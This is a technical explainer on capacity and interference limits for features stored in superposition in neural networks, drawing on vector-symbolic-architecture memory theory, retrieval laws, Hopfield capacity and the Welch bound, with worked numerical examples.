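# Capacity and interference limits for computation carried out in superposition

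## Features, directions and interference

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. Researchers often describe these lists in terms of *features*, properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". A list of d numbers has room for only d fully separate features. It can carry many more in *superposition*, where features share the numbers, if few features are present on any one input. Sharing causes *interference*, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others present. The size of that error limits how many features a layer can carry and how many new ones the next layer can compute from them.

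### Activations and feature directions

Each number in such a list is the *activation* of one *neuron*. The whole list is the *activation vector*, a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of neurons, called the layer's *width*.

Today's language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the *residual stream*, as a running sum. It starts as a fixed vector for the token, and every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds a linear projection of its result back in. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one token at a time. In an MLP layer, a matrix maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, each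 neuron applies a simple nonlinear function, and a second matrix maps the results back to the stream. The simplest such function, and the usual one in the theory, is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, a hundred neurons have added their outputs to the stream for every dimension it has, so one should expect crowding.

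The usual model of what the stream holds is linear. Feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ, a vector of length 1, and the activation vector h is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's value xᵢ:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Here m is the *dictionary size*, the number of features that could be present, and k is the *activity*, the number present on one input. For an on/off feature, xᵢ is 1 or 0. A feature may be a very complicated function of the text; only the step from features to activations is linear. The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A practical reason to expect directions is that a neuron's input is a weighted sum, so the next layer can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

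The model is an approximation, because some quantities in language models lie on circles or other curves. There is also no satisfactory definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the third. Calculating interference doesn't require any of these definitions, only the features' directions and how often the features occur together.

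Two directions at right angles have a dot product of zero, and readings along them do not affect each other. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, because orthogonal vectors are linearly independent and no more than d vectors in that space can be. Past that point some directions must overlap, and there is a floor under how much. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the standard argument. Put all the dot products wᵢ·wⱼ into an m-by-m table. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them differ from zero. The squares of the entries then sum to at least m²/d, and taking away the diagonal leaves

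sum of squared overlaps ≥ m(m − d)/d

When m unit vectors represent features in d dimensions and m is much larger than d, the mean squared overlap between distinct vectors is at least about 1/d. The root-mean-square overlap therefore cannot be much below 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. But the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d if overlaps up to some small fixed size are allowed.

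### Signal and interference

To read feature i, take the dot product of the activation vector with wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), with the sum over all j other than i

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Much older work on vector memories calls the same sum crosstalk.

Its typical size is easy to find when the directions are random, and Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, sets out the calculation in full. Draw every direction independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. Fix wᵢ and turn the axes so that it lies along the first one. Its overlap with another direction wⱼ is now just the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the overlap averages zero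 and has variance 1/d. The overlaps with different active features are independent and their variances add. For on/off features, the interference on a feature that is absent has variance k/d. On a feature that is present it has variance (k − 1)/d, since a feature does not interfere with itself. Either way the typical size is about

√(k/d)

The square root comes from cancellation between positive and negative overlaps. If k overlaps of size 1/√d all had the same sign, the interference would be k/√d, which is larger by a factor of √k.

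With 4,096 dimensions and 64 active features, the interference is typically 1/8, against a signal of 1. A detector that counts a feature as present when the reading exceeds 1/2 has a margin of four standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, an absent feature exceeds this threshold about 3 times in 100,000, so 100,000 absent features produce about three false detections per input. The typical interference, √(k/d), does not depend on the dictionary size, but a larger dictionary gives more chances for an unusually large error.

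According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the largest overlap that a feature has with any other is of order √(ln m/d) for random directions, and optimally placed directions do essentially no better at realistic widths. One measurement suggests that some directions in real networks resemble random ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the vectors that represent tokens in the output layers of four families of open language models and found that their mean squared overlap falls roughly as 1/d, as it would for random directions. Those vectors can be read directly from the weights, but the same measurement can't be made for features inside the network because nobody has the true list of them.

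The weaker assumption is that the interference averages to zero. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. The network represented words that tend to occur together with partly aligned directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Such interference is useful on ordinary inputs but presumably misleads on unusual ones, such as Vompa's example of Christmas in July. So √(k/d) is a baseline for features that occur independently, and correlated features can do better or worse.

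### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number, h. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. Their directions are +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The estimates of the first and second features are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x₁, x₂ | Probability | h | Reading of x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
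| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

The readout fails only in the last row, where both features are on and cancel. Each feature then has an expected squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so the readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. At p = 0.01, the readout fails on average once in 10,000 inputs and explains 99% of the variance. No readout can be correct both when the two features are on and when they are off, because h is the same in both cases.

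A linear readout does far worse. Its best prediction of x₁ is p + h/2, and the share of variance it explains is the squared correlation between x₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the share is one half, however rare the features are. The problem is the third row, where only the second feature is on and the linear readout predicts p − 1/2 for the first instead of 0. A flatter slope would shrink both this error and the signal. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero without shrinking the signal.

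If the goal is only to detect whether x₁ is on, thresholding h at 1/2 fails only when both features are on, but thresholding is a nonlinear step.

Storing only the first feature and reading the second as always off gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing gives 2p², which is lower whenever p is below 1/2. A fairer comparison is with guessing the average for the missing feature, which gives an error of p(1 − p), and sharing beats that when p is below 1/3. The same trade-off appears in larger networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) starts from a code in which every stored feature has its own orthogonal direction and adds one more feature exactly opposite an existing one. For rare, independent features, storing the extra feature removes error of order p and adds interference error of order p², so the code without superposition is never the best available.

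### Superposition and mixed neurons

Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps that of at least one other feature in the set and a single decoder can recover all the features from the activation vector to within a stated error. Shi and colleagues adopt the same definition. The interesting case is when the set contains more than d features. Without the recovery condition, any set of overlapping directions would count, even if no decoder could recover the features.

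The definition concerns directions, not individual neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Superposition would explain them, since some neurons must respond to more than one feature when there are more features than neurons. But rotating a code that has no superposition can also produce them. For example, if two neurons store one feature each, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the first neuron carry (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the two feature directions are still orthogonal, so they don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original code exactly.

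The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that connect to it without changing the network's behaviour. The neurons of an MLP layer do have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Researchers currently disagree about how mixed the neurons of real language models are, and mixed neurons alone are not enough to establish superposition.

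### The toy models of 2022

Most of the present discussion goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who trained small networks on synthetic data. They trace the idea of superposition to earlier work by Arora and co-authors, who suggested that the vector of an ambiguous word is a superposition of vectors for its senses. That earlier work lacked a network in which researchers could observe superposition while knowing the true features.

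Their first model uses a matrix W to map m feature values to d numbers, then approximates the original values as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a trainable offset for each feature. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, the *sparsity*, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Without the ReLU, a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions stores the five most important features and ignores the rest, at any sparsity. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are usually present. As they become rarer, it starts to store extra features, the less important first, initially in opposite pairs like the +1 and −1 above. With five features and two dimensions, the code changes from two orthogonal features to two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, then to a pentagon at 90%.

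Superposition is worthwhile when features are rare, because most inputs then contain at most one. When a single feature is present, a ReLU removes negative interference without shrinking the signal. A slightly negative offset also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the signal a little. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidy polygons were partly specific to their toy setting, and the clusters that Prieto and colleagues found in word data support this suspicion.

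The second model in *Toy Models of Superposition* is more relevant here than the first because it has to compute something, the absolute value of each input between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. Another network had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values separately. When the features were common, each neuron served one feature. When they were rare, neurons served several features at once, and the network approximated more than 20 absolute values.

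Unequal weights can move nearly all the interference to one output, where a second neuron can cancel it. Suppose a neuron takes in x₁ with weight 2 and x₂ with weight −1/2, and sends its result to the first output with weight 1/2 and to the second with weight 2. If only x₂ is on, at −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives a false contribution of 1/4. If only x₁ is on, at 1, the activation is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, and the second receives a false 4. With equal weights, each false contribution would have been 1. The second neuron cancels the false 4 by pushing the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. This cancellation does harm only when x₂ is also on.

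This network is good evidence that training can find shared circuits, but weaker evidence about transformers, because every input and output feature here has its own coordinate and features share neurons only in the middle layer. It also gives no rule for how many functions can share a given number of neurons. The paper notes that the losses cannot provide one, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

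### Storing, reading and computing

The word "capacity" refers to at least three quantities in this literature, and they can differ enormously. One is the number of features that a layer can store. If storing a feature only means giving it a direction nearly orthogonal to the rest, this number is exponential in the width d. If it means holding the information in any form, width alone sets no limit, because the digits of a single perfectly precise number could record every feature. A finite limit then requires some assumption about precision or noise.

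Well-separated directions are not enough for reading features, because features arrive as sums. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by placing red, green and blue in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, as far apart as three directions can be there. A dark red (one third red, no green, no blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If at most two of the three colours are present at once, each point can come from only one combination. The number of features one can read depends on how many occur together, whether the readout is linear, and whether it must succeed on every input or only on most of them.

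Computing a new feature can require a nonlinearity even when a layer holds the input features perfectly. Suppose the inputs are two on/off features, x₁ and x₂, and a later layer must compute their logical AND. A weighted sum that gives 0 when neither is on and 0 when either one is on alone must also give 0 when both are on, so a linear readout can't compute the AND, but a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) can. With one such neuron for every pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons, and the number of new features, q, would never exceed the number of neurons. For q to exceed it, the pairs have to share neurons, as the absolute values did, and each shared neuron adds its own interference to the outputs that use it.

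## How many items one vector can hold

The theory of how many items can be stored in one vector and retrieved is older than the study of superposition in language models. It comes from *vector symbolic architectures* (VSAs), also called hyperdimensional computing, which represent symbols as long random vectors and combine them with a few fixed operations. Their designers wanted to do with vectors what ordinary programs do with lists and records. Because the vectors' directions are chosen at random, one can calculate the interference almost exactly. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) uses "computing in superposition" for the whole field, which is broader than the term's other meaning of computing more new features than there are neurons.

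### Bundling, binding and cleanup

A VSA first gives every symbol its own random vector of d numbers, for example the results of d coin flips written as +1 and −1. Two such vectors are nearly orthogonal when d is large. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) describes the operations that most of these schemes share.

*Bundling* adds vectors. The sum is similar to each of the vectors added, so it can represent a set. It is also the sum of directions used in the linear model of a neural network, with every value equal to 1.

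A bundle does not record which members belong together. If it contains "currency", "capital", "dollar" and "Washington", nothing in it connects the dollar with the currency. *Binding* makes the connection by combining two vectors into a third that resembles neither. For vectors of +1s and −1s, the simplest way is to multiply them entry by entry. Multiplying the result by either vector then recovers the other, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, and this is called *unbinding*.

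Unbinding from a bundle gives a noisy vector because the other pairs also contribute to the result. *Cleanup* compares this vector with every symbol in a stored dictionary and returns the one with the largest dot product.

Here is a record with two role-filler pairs in eight dimensions:

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| currency | +1 −1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1 |
| dollar | +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1 −1 |
| capital | +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 |
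| Washington | −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 |
| currency × dollar | +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 +1 |
| capital × Washington | −1 +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 −1 |
| record (sum of the two products) | 0 0 +2 0 +2 −2 −2 0 |
| record × currency | 0 0 +2 0 −2 +2 −2 0 |

The last row is the answer to the query "what is the currency?" before cleanup. Its dot products with the four symbols, divided by 8, are 1 for dollar, 1/2 for capital, 0 for currency and −1/2 for Washington, so cleanup returns dollar. The typical interference is √(k/d) = √(2/8) = 1/2, so another draw of the vectors could easily have produced a wrong answer. In 10,000 dimensions, the typical interference would be 0.014.

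The record stores the dollar across all its coordinates, so the same query would work on any half of them, with interference larger by a factor of √2.

One can also compute with whole records. Schlegel and colleagues retell Pentti Kanerva's example of finding Mexico's equivalent of the dollar. The United States and Mexico each have a record with a name, a currency and a capital, and the two records are bound together. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the result is a sum of nine products. In three of them the roles match and cancel, which leaves pairs such as dollar × peso. Binding this sum with "dollar" gives the peso plus eight unrelated vectors, and cleanup finds the peso, but the interference has risen from √(3/d) to √(9/d). In general, binding two bundles of k items makes k² terms and interference of about k/√d, so computing with bundles needs many more dimensions than reading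 them.

Unbinding two vectors requires knowing one of them. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) tested a harder problem, in which a search procedure had to find three unknown factors from their product alone. With vectors derived from an optical system, the number of combinations the procedure could search reliably grew roughly as d to the power 1.56.

### Holographic reduced representations

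Entry-by-entry multiplication is only one way to bind. An older idea is to multiply every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and keep the whole d-by-d table. Unbinding is then exact, but the result is no longer a vector of length d, and binding it to something else makes it larger again. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, compresses the table by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. This operation is *circular convolution*:

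(a ⊛ b)ⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ bⱼ₋ᵢ, with the indices taken modulo d

A bound pair also has d entries, so it can be part of another pair. This lets a single vector represent nested structures, such as the parts of a sentence.

A related sum, circular correlation, approximately undoes the convolution if the entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d. Suppose a trace stores only x bound to c. Correlating the trace with c gives, at each position j, xⱼ times the sum of the squares of c's entries, which is close to 1, plus many cross terms. The cross terms add up to noise with mean zero and variance (d − 1)/d², almost the same as xⱼ's variance of 1/d. So even with one stored pair, noise makes up about half the variance of the output.

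Cleanup still works because the noise points in no particular direction. The noise's dot product with any one symbol is of order 1/√d, while the noisy vector's dot product with the correct symbol is about 1. Plate explains that the trace holds enough information to recognise the vectors in it but far too little to reconstruct them. With 1,024 possible items, identifying three pairs takes just under 60 bits, which fit easily in 512 numbers, whereas storing the six vectors in full would take 3,072 numbers.

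A Fourier transform turns circular convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication, so a later variant uses vectors of complex numbers with magnitude 1 from the start. Binding adds the angles of matching entries and unbinding subtracts them, with no error for a single pair.

### The retrieval law

*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) shows how many pairs can be added before cleanup starts to fail, for a list of k symbols each drawn at random from a dictionary of m. The memory binds each symbol to a key for its position and adds up the k pairs. To recall the symbol at a position, it unbinds the sum with that position's key, takes the dot product of the result with each of the m symbols, and picks the symbol with the largest.

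With vectors of length 1, the reading for the correct symbol averages 1 and the readings for the m − 1 wrong symbols average 0. As with random feature directions, the overlaps with the other stored items give every reading a variance of about k/d. The distance between the correct and the wrong averages, measured in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*:

s = √(d/k)

This is one divided by the typical interference √(k/d).

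To get the accuracy, measure all readings in standard deviations. The correct reading is then h + s, where h is a standard normal variable. A single wrong reading stays below it with probability Φ(h + s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and all m − 1 stay below it with probability Φ(h + s) to the power m − 1. Averaging over h gives

accuracy = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)ᵐ⁻¹ dh

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all h. If s is zero, the accuracy is 1/m, as it should be for guessing.

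Frady and colleagues compared this formula with simulations of several architectures, and it fitted all of them. The architectures used entries of ±1, normally distributed entries or complex numbers, and bound vectors by shuffling coordinates, by convolution, by rotating angles or by applying a random orthogonal matrix. The formula fits all these kinds of entries because their variance cancels out. Let the entries have mean zero and variance v. The signal is a sum of d squares, about dv. Each of the k items contributes d products of independent entries, each with variance v², so the noise has a standard deviation of v√(kd). Dividing the signal by the noise gives √(d/k), which does not depend on v. The method of binding does not matter either, as long as it preserves lengths and turns a vector into one that looks unrelated to the original. The formula holds even for vectors that are mostly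 zeros, until they are so sparse that some have no nonzero entries.

The exact distribution of the vectors' entries matters only for small k. Vectors with normally distributed entries vary in length, which adds 2/d to the variance of the correct reading. Vectors of ±1s don't have this extra variance because they all have the same length.

Noise in the memory lowers the sensitivity. If a tenth of the signs in a vector of ±1s flip at random before the readout, the signal shrinks to 80% of its original size, and the vector can hold 36% fewer items at the same accuracy.

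The integral has no simple solution, but there is a good approximation for small error rates. With only two symbols in the dictionary, recall fails when the difference between the two readings is negative. This difference has mean s and variance 2, and a standard bound on the tail of the normal distribution puts the error probability at no more than ½exp(−s²/4). With m symbols there are m − 1 such comparisons. Treating them as independent and adding up their errors gives an error rate of ε = ½(m − 1)exp(−s²/4), or

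s² = 4[ln(m − 1) − ln(2ε)]

The number of items then follows from k = d/s².

### An example with 10,000 dimensions

With d = 10,000 and an allowed error rate of 1%, the closed form for the 26 letters and a space (m = 27) gives s² = 4(3.26 + 3.91) = 28.7, so the number of items one vector can hold, k, is about 349. For a million symbols, s² rises to 70.9 and k falls to about 141.

Both numbers are too low. Solving the full integral numerically gives 466 and 189:

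| Dictionary size m | Items k, closed form | Items k, with a tighter tail formula | Items k, full integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 349 | 442 | 466 |
| 1,000,000 | 141 | 162 | 189 |

The middle column uses a more accurate approximation to the tail of the normal distribution, also from Frady and colleagues. It closes most of the gap for the small dictionary but less than half of it for the large one. The rest of the gap comes from treating the comparisons as independent, when they all use the same reading of the correct symbol. If that reading is unusually low, several wrong symbols may have higher readings at once. The closed form counts each of these as a separate error, although the memory has made only one.

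Increasing the dictionary from 27 symbols to a million, a factor of 37,000, reduces the number of items a vector can hold by a factor of only 2.5. The number of dimensions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of items stored, but only logarithmically with the dictionary size. A network can therefore accommodate a very large number of possible features much more easily than it can accommodate many features present at once.

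A readout has to determine for each feature in a neural network whether it is present, because features don't come in numbered positions with exactly one symbol in each. Frady and colleagues treat this as a separate task, called detection. Suppose a million features are possible, and the readout is allowed to miss 1% of those present and report one false feature per hundred inputs. The threshold then has to lie 5.6 standard deviations above 0 to limit false reports from the million absent features, and 2.3 standard deviations below 1 to limit misses. So s must be 7.9, which puts the threshold at 0.71. With this s, 10,000 dimensions can carry about 159 features at a time, slightly fewer than the earlier 189.

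### Bits per neuron

Item counts are hard to compare when the dictionaries differ, so papers also report capacity in bits per neuron. Identifying one symbol out of m takes log₂ m bits. In the example, the 466 letters carry about 0.22 bits per neuron and the 189 symbols from the large dictionary carry about 0.37, after a small deduction for errors.

Frady and colleagues report Plate's estimate as at least 0.16 bits per neuron. Their theory gives nearly 0.4 for 27 symbols and slightly over 0.5 for large dictionaries. For large dictionaries, most of the increase comes from better approximations, which put the limit at 0.39 if almost every item has to be right. The rest comes from considering overloaded memories. For 27 symbols and 10,000 dimensions, the theory's integral shows stored information peaking near 1,500 items, where about three in ten are retrieved incorrectly. With so many errors,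 the half-bit figure is of little use to a system that needs each item to be right.

A vector of ±1s across d neurons can store up to 1 bit per neuron if it represents a single symbol from a dictionary of nearly 2ᵈ. In a network of 100 neurons, adding a second symbol reduces the maximum to about 0.5 bits per neuron, and longer lists reduce it to about 0.2. Superposition therefore stores information inefficiently, but each item can be read individually with one unbinding and added with one addition.

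Measuring capacity per neuron also makes it look higher than measuring it per stored bit, because each neuron holds a sum of many ±1s, which takes several bits to store. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025) uses the same list-recall test and reports the information both per dimension and per stored bit. Frady and colleagues found that a memory that keeps taking in new items while old ones fade lets you recover at most about 0.08 bits per bit of storage, with neurons of about 4 to 6 bits.

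Capacity is lower for lists of arbitrary real numbers than for lists of symbols. If a vector of d neurons stores k lists of m independent numbers each, all km numbers interfere with one another, and the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is d/(km). Even a ratio of 1, which is very poor fidelity, requires one neuron for every stored number. The large capacities for symbols depend on having only k of the km possible position-symbol pairs present, with the rest exactly zero.

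### Guarantees for sets, pairs and matrix memories

The retrieval law describes average accuracy and relies on a normal approximation. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, instead prove how many dimensions are enough for a task to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of the vectors. Their results leave out constant factors, so they show how the required width grows but not its exact value.

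For bundles formed by plain addition, rounding a dot product to the nearest whole number gives the exact number of symbols that two sets have in common. If the sizes of the two sets multiply to at most N, a width of order N log(M/δ) makes this work for M pairs of sets at once. Testing every symbol in the dictionary against one set of k items is the case N = k and M = m. It needs a width of order

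k log(m/δ)

This has the same form as the retrieval law, but the requirement is stricter because all m answers must be right at once.

Some architectures round the sum by keeping only the sign of each entry. Clarkson and colleagues show that a width of order k log(m/δ) is still enough for testing membership. For large k, each entry of the rounded sum agrees with a given member with probability about 1/2 + 1/√(2πk), and the test adds up this small advantage over all d entries. Rounding lowers the squared sensitivity from d/k to 2d/(πk), so it requires about 1.6 times the width. These results assume that the memory rounds only once, after all the items have been added. If it rounds after each addition, the trace of an early item decays exponentially.

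Bundles of bound pairs are harder to analyse because pairs can share symbols. If a bundle contains a × b, b × c and a × c, any two of these products determine the third, so they are not independent. Estimating the number of items in a plain bundle to within a relative error η takes a width of order log(1/δ)/η². For a bundle of k pairs, the proven width is of order log³(k/(ηδ))/η², though the cube might be an artifact of the proof technique. In a record, which is a common case, each key occurs once, and keys and values come from separate dictionaries. Testing a record for a given pair again takes a width of order k log(m/δ), even after rounding to signs.

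Clarkson and colleagues also analyse *Hopfield networks*, a classic memory that stores vectors in a d-by-d matrix of weights. For every stored vector of ±1s, it multiplies each entry by each other entry and adds the resulting table to the matrix. To recall a vector from a damaged copy, it multiplies the copy by the matrix and takes the signs. Their theorem guarantees that this returns a given vector in one step, with failure probability at most δ, if the copy has no gaps or errors and the number of stored vectors is at most

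d/(4 ln(2d/δ))

For d = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the guarantee covers 172 items, or half as many if half of the entries are missing. A matrix of 100 million weights thus holds about as many items as the single vector of 10,000 numbers in the example above. However, the matrix returns whole vectors from fragments, while the bundle needs a separate dictionary for cleanup.

The Hopfield± network multiplies each table by a random +1 or −1 before adding it, which raises the number of vectors it can hold to about d², apart from logarithmic factors. For two vectors a and b scaled to length 1, the overlap between their tables is (a·b)². This overlap is never negative and averages 1/d, so k tables with the same sign add up to an interference of k/d. With random signs the overlaps cancel, and the interference falls to about √(3k)/d. Interference in an ordinary bundle grows as √k instead of k for the same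 reason. Per stored number, the matrix is then nearly as efficient as a bundle for recognising which vectors it contains.

### What the comparison experiments found

Schlegel and colleagues tested the existing architectures against one another. In their first experiment they drew 1,000 random symbols, bundled between 2 and 50 of them, and looked up which symbols were most similar to the bundle. They varied the width from 4 to 1,156, repeated each setting ten times and noted the smallest width that recovered 99% of the items. In a second experiment they bundled bound pairs and recovered each member by unbinding with its partner. These are the widths needed for 15 vectors and for 15 pairs in six of the architectures:

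| Entries of the symbol vectors | Entries of the bundle | Width for 15 vectors | Width for 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | whole numbers | 470 | 490 |
| ±1 | signs only | 790 | 780 |
| normally distributed, bound by convolution | real numbers | 510 | 520 |
| complex numbers of length 1 | angles only | 330 | 340 |
| mostly 0, some 1, shifted in segments | 0 or 1 | 320 | 410 |
| mostly 0, some 1, shifted as a whole | 0 or 1 | 320 | 570 |

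The required width grew linearly with the number of items, as the retrieval law predicts. For 15 items, 1,000 symbols and 1% error, the integral gives a width of about 490, close to the measured 470, although the task differs slightly because its items have no positions. Keeping only signs raised the width by a factor of 1.7, near the calculated 1.6. Schlegel and colleagues also fixed the number of items at ten and enlarged the dictionary, and the width grew only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size.

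Most architectures needed almost no more dimensions for bound pairs than for single vectors, but the sparse ones needed about 28% and 78% more.

The complex vectors look much better than the others, but Schlegel and colleagues count a complex number as one dimension. Frady and colleagues count it as two neurons, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part, which makes the width 660. Most of the difference between architectures comes from what each one allows a single dimension to hold.

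### The residual stream as a bundle

A transformer's residual stream, like a bundle, is a sum. Treating it as a plain sum ignores the normalisation steps between layers, an approximation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also makes, but rescaling a vector does not change which symbol has the largest dot product with it. Residual streams also have thousands of dimensions, which is in the right range.

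It is less clear whether transformers bind. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets attention as a soft form of unbinding. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then averages those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match. On this interpretation, the keys are roles, the values are fillers, the query specifies a role, and the residual stream bundles the retrieved fillers. Overlapping roles would then interfere with each other, which would explain why models sometimes mix up variables. Dhayalkar concedes that the analogy holds only approximately, because real keys are not orthogonal and attention often spreads over many tokens. The paper proposes ways to measure the resemblance but includes no experiments that do so.

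A transformer keeps a separate key and value for every token instead of adding them all into one vector, so looking up an earlier token doesn't require unbinding it from a bundle. The retrieval law applies to what a single token's stream holds after the lookup, but it doesn't limit how many tokens attention can search.

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) connects the two fields more practically, by training a neural network to translate a language model's activations into a VSA code with 4,096 dimensions and random vectors for 2,996 concepts. For a prompt such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", the target was the bundle of the two bound pairs, and unbinding then extracted single concepts. The method recovered meaningful concepts from several language models. But the VSA structure comes from the training targets, so the translation could succeed even if the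 language model represents the pairs differently.

The biggest difference between the theory and real networks is that a transformer learns its directions, whereas Plate's decoding and the retrieval law both assume random vectors with independent entries. Learning does not always help. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017), a network that learned both its codes and its readout recalled lists of random symbols no better than the theory predicts for random codes. In 2018, Frady and colleagues did find a gain when km was no larger than about d, but training the readout alone gave the same gain. However, the symbols in these tests were independent and equally likely, so there was no structure that learned codes could use. Reading all the items jointly, with methods that exploit sparsity, can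 also help.

Text has plenty of such structure, and the word model of Prieto and colleagues, which gave partly aligned directions to words that occur together, shows that networks use it. The overlaps between aligned directions no longer cancel. Suppose ten features are present that usually occur with an eleventh, and each of their directions overlaps the eleventh's by 0.1. If the signs of the overlaps were random, the interference on the eleventh would typically be 0.1 × √10, or about 0.3. If all the overlaps are positive, the interference is 1, as large as the signal of a feature that is present. On most inputs the eleventh feature is present and the extra signal helps, but when it is absent, a simple dot product gives the same value as if it were present. At a width of 4,096, the retrieval law would predict interference of only 0.05 from ten active features.

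## How the method of reading changes the limit

According to the memory theory's detection calculation, 10,000 dimensions can carry about 159 of a million possible features at a time. A theorem about linear readouts seems to allow far fewer, while a classical result in signal processing allows more. All three results are correct, but they make different assumptions about the readout, the inputs it must handle or the error it may make. A layer has a definite capacity only when all of these are specified.

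### The floor under interference

The squared overlaps between m unit vectors in d dimensions sum to at least m(m − d)/d, as derived earlier. This total covers m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average, so

largest overlap ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

This is the *Welch bound*. When m is much larger than d, it is about 1/√d.

A linear readout can take the dot product of the activation vector with a *probe vector* vᵢ, chosen to avoid the other features, instead of with the feature's own direction wᵢ. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses a short rank argument to show that this freedom does not lower the floor. If each probe vector is scaled so that vᵢ·wᵢ = 1, the m-by-m table of dot products vᵢ·wⱼ has a diagonal that sums to m. The table is the product of an m-by-d and a d-by-m matrix, so its rank is at most d. In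 any such table, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most d times the sum of all the squared entries, so the squared entries sum to at least m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of m leaves the same floor as before, m(m − d)/d.

Random directions almost reach this floor. In seven random codes that Borobia and colleagues tested with the best possible probe vectors, the mean squared interference was at most 0.05% above it, so being close to the floor is not evidence that a network has learned an efficient arrangement. They also measured 40 released matrices of learned directions, most of them from *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. All 40 were further from the floor than random codes, by 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders fitted to a randomly initialised copy of the same model stayed within 0.7%, so the excess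 probably comes from what the model had learned.

If no overlap between two features exceeds μ, then k active on/off features add at most kμ of interference to any reading, and a threshold at 1/2 reads every input correctly as long as kμ is below 1/2. But the Welch bound implies that μ is at least about 1/√d in d dimensions, so in 4,096 dimensions this worst-case argument covers at most about 32 active features.

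### Three directions that sum to zero

The three colour directions, set 120 degrees apart, have pairwise overlaps of −1/2. The magnitude of this overlap equals the Welch bound for three vectors in a plane, so no arrangement has a smaller worst overlap. But the three directions sum to zero, so the activation vector is the same when all three features are on as when none are, and no readout can distinguish the two cases.

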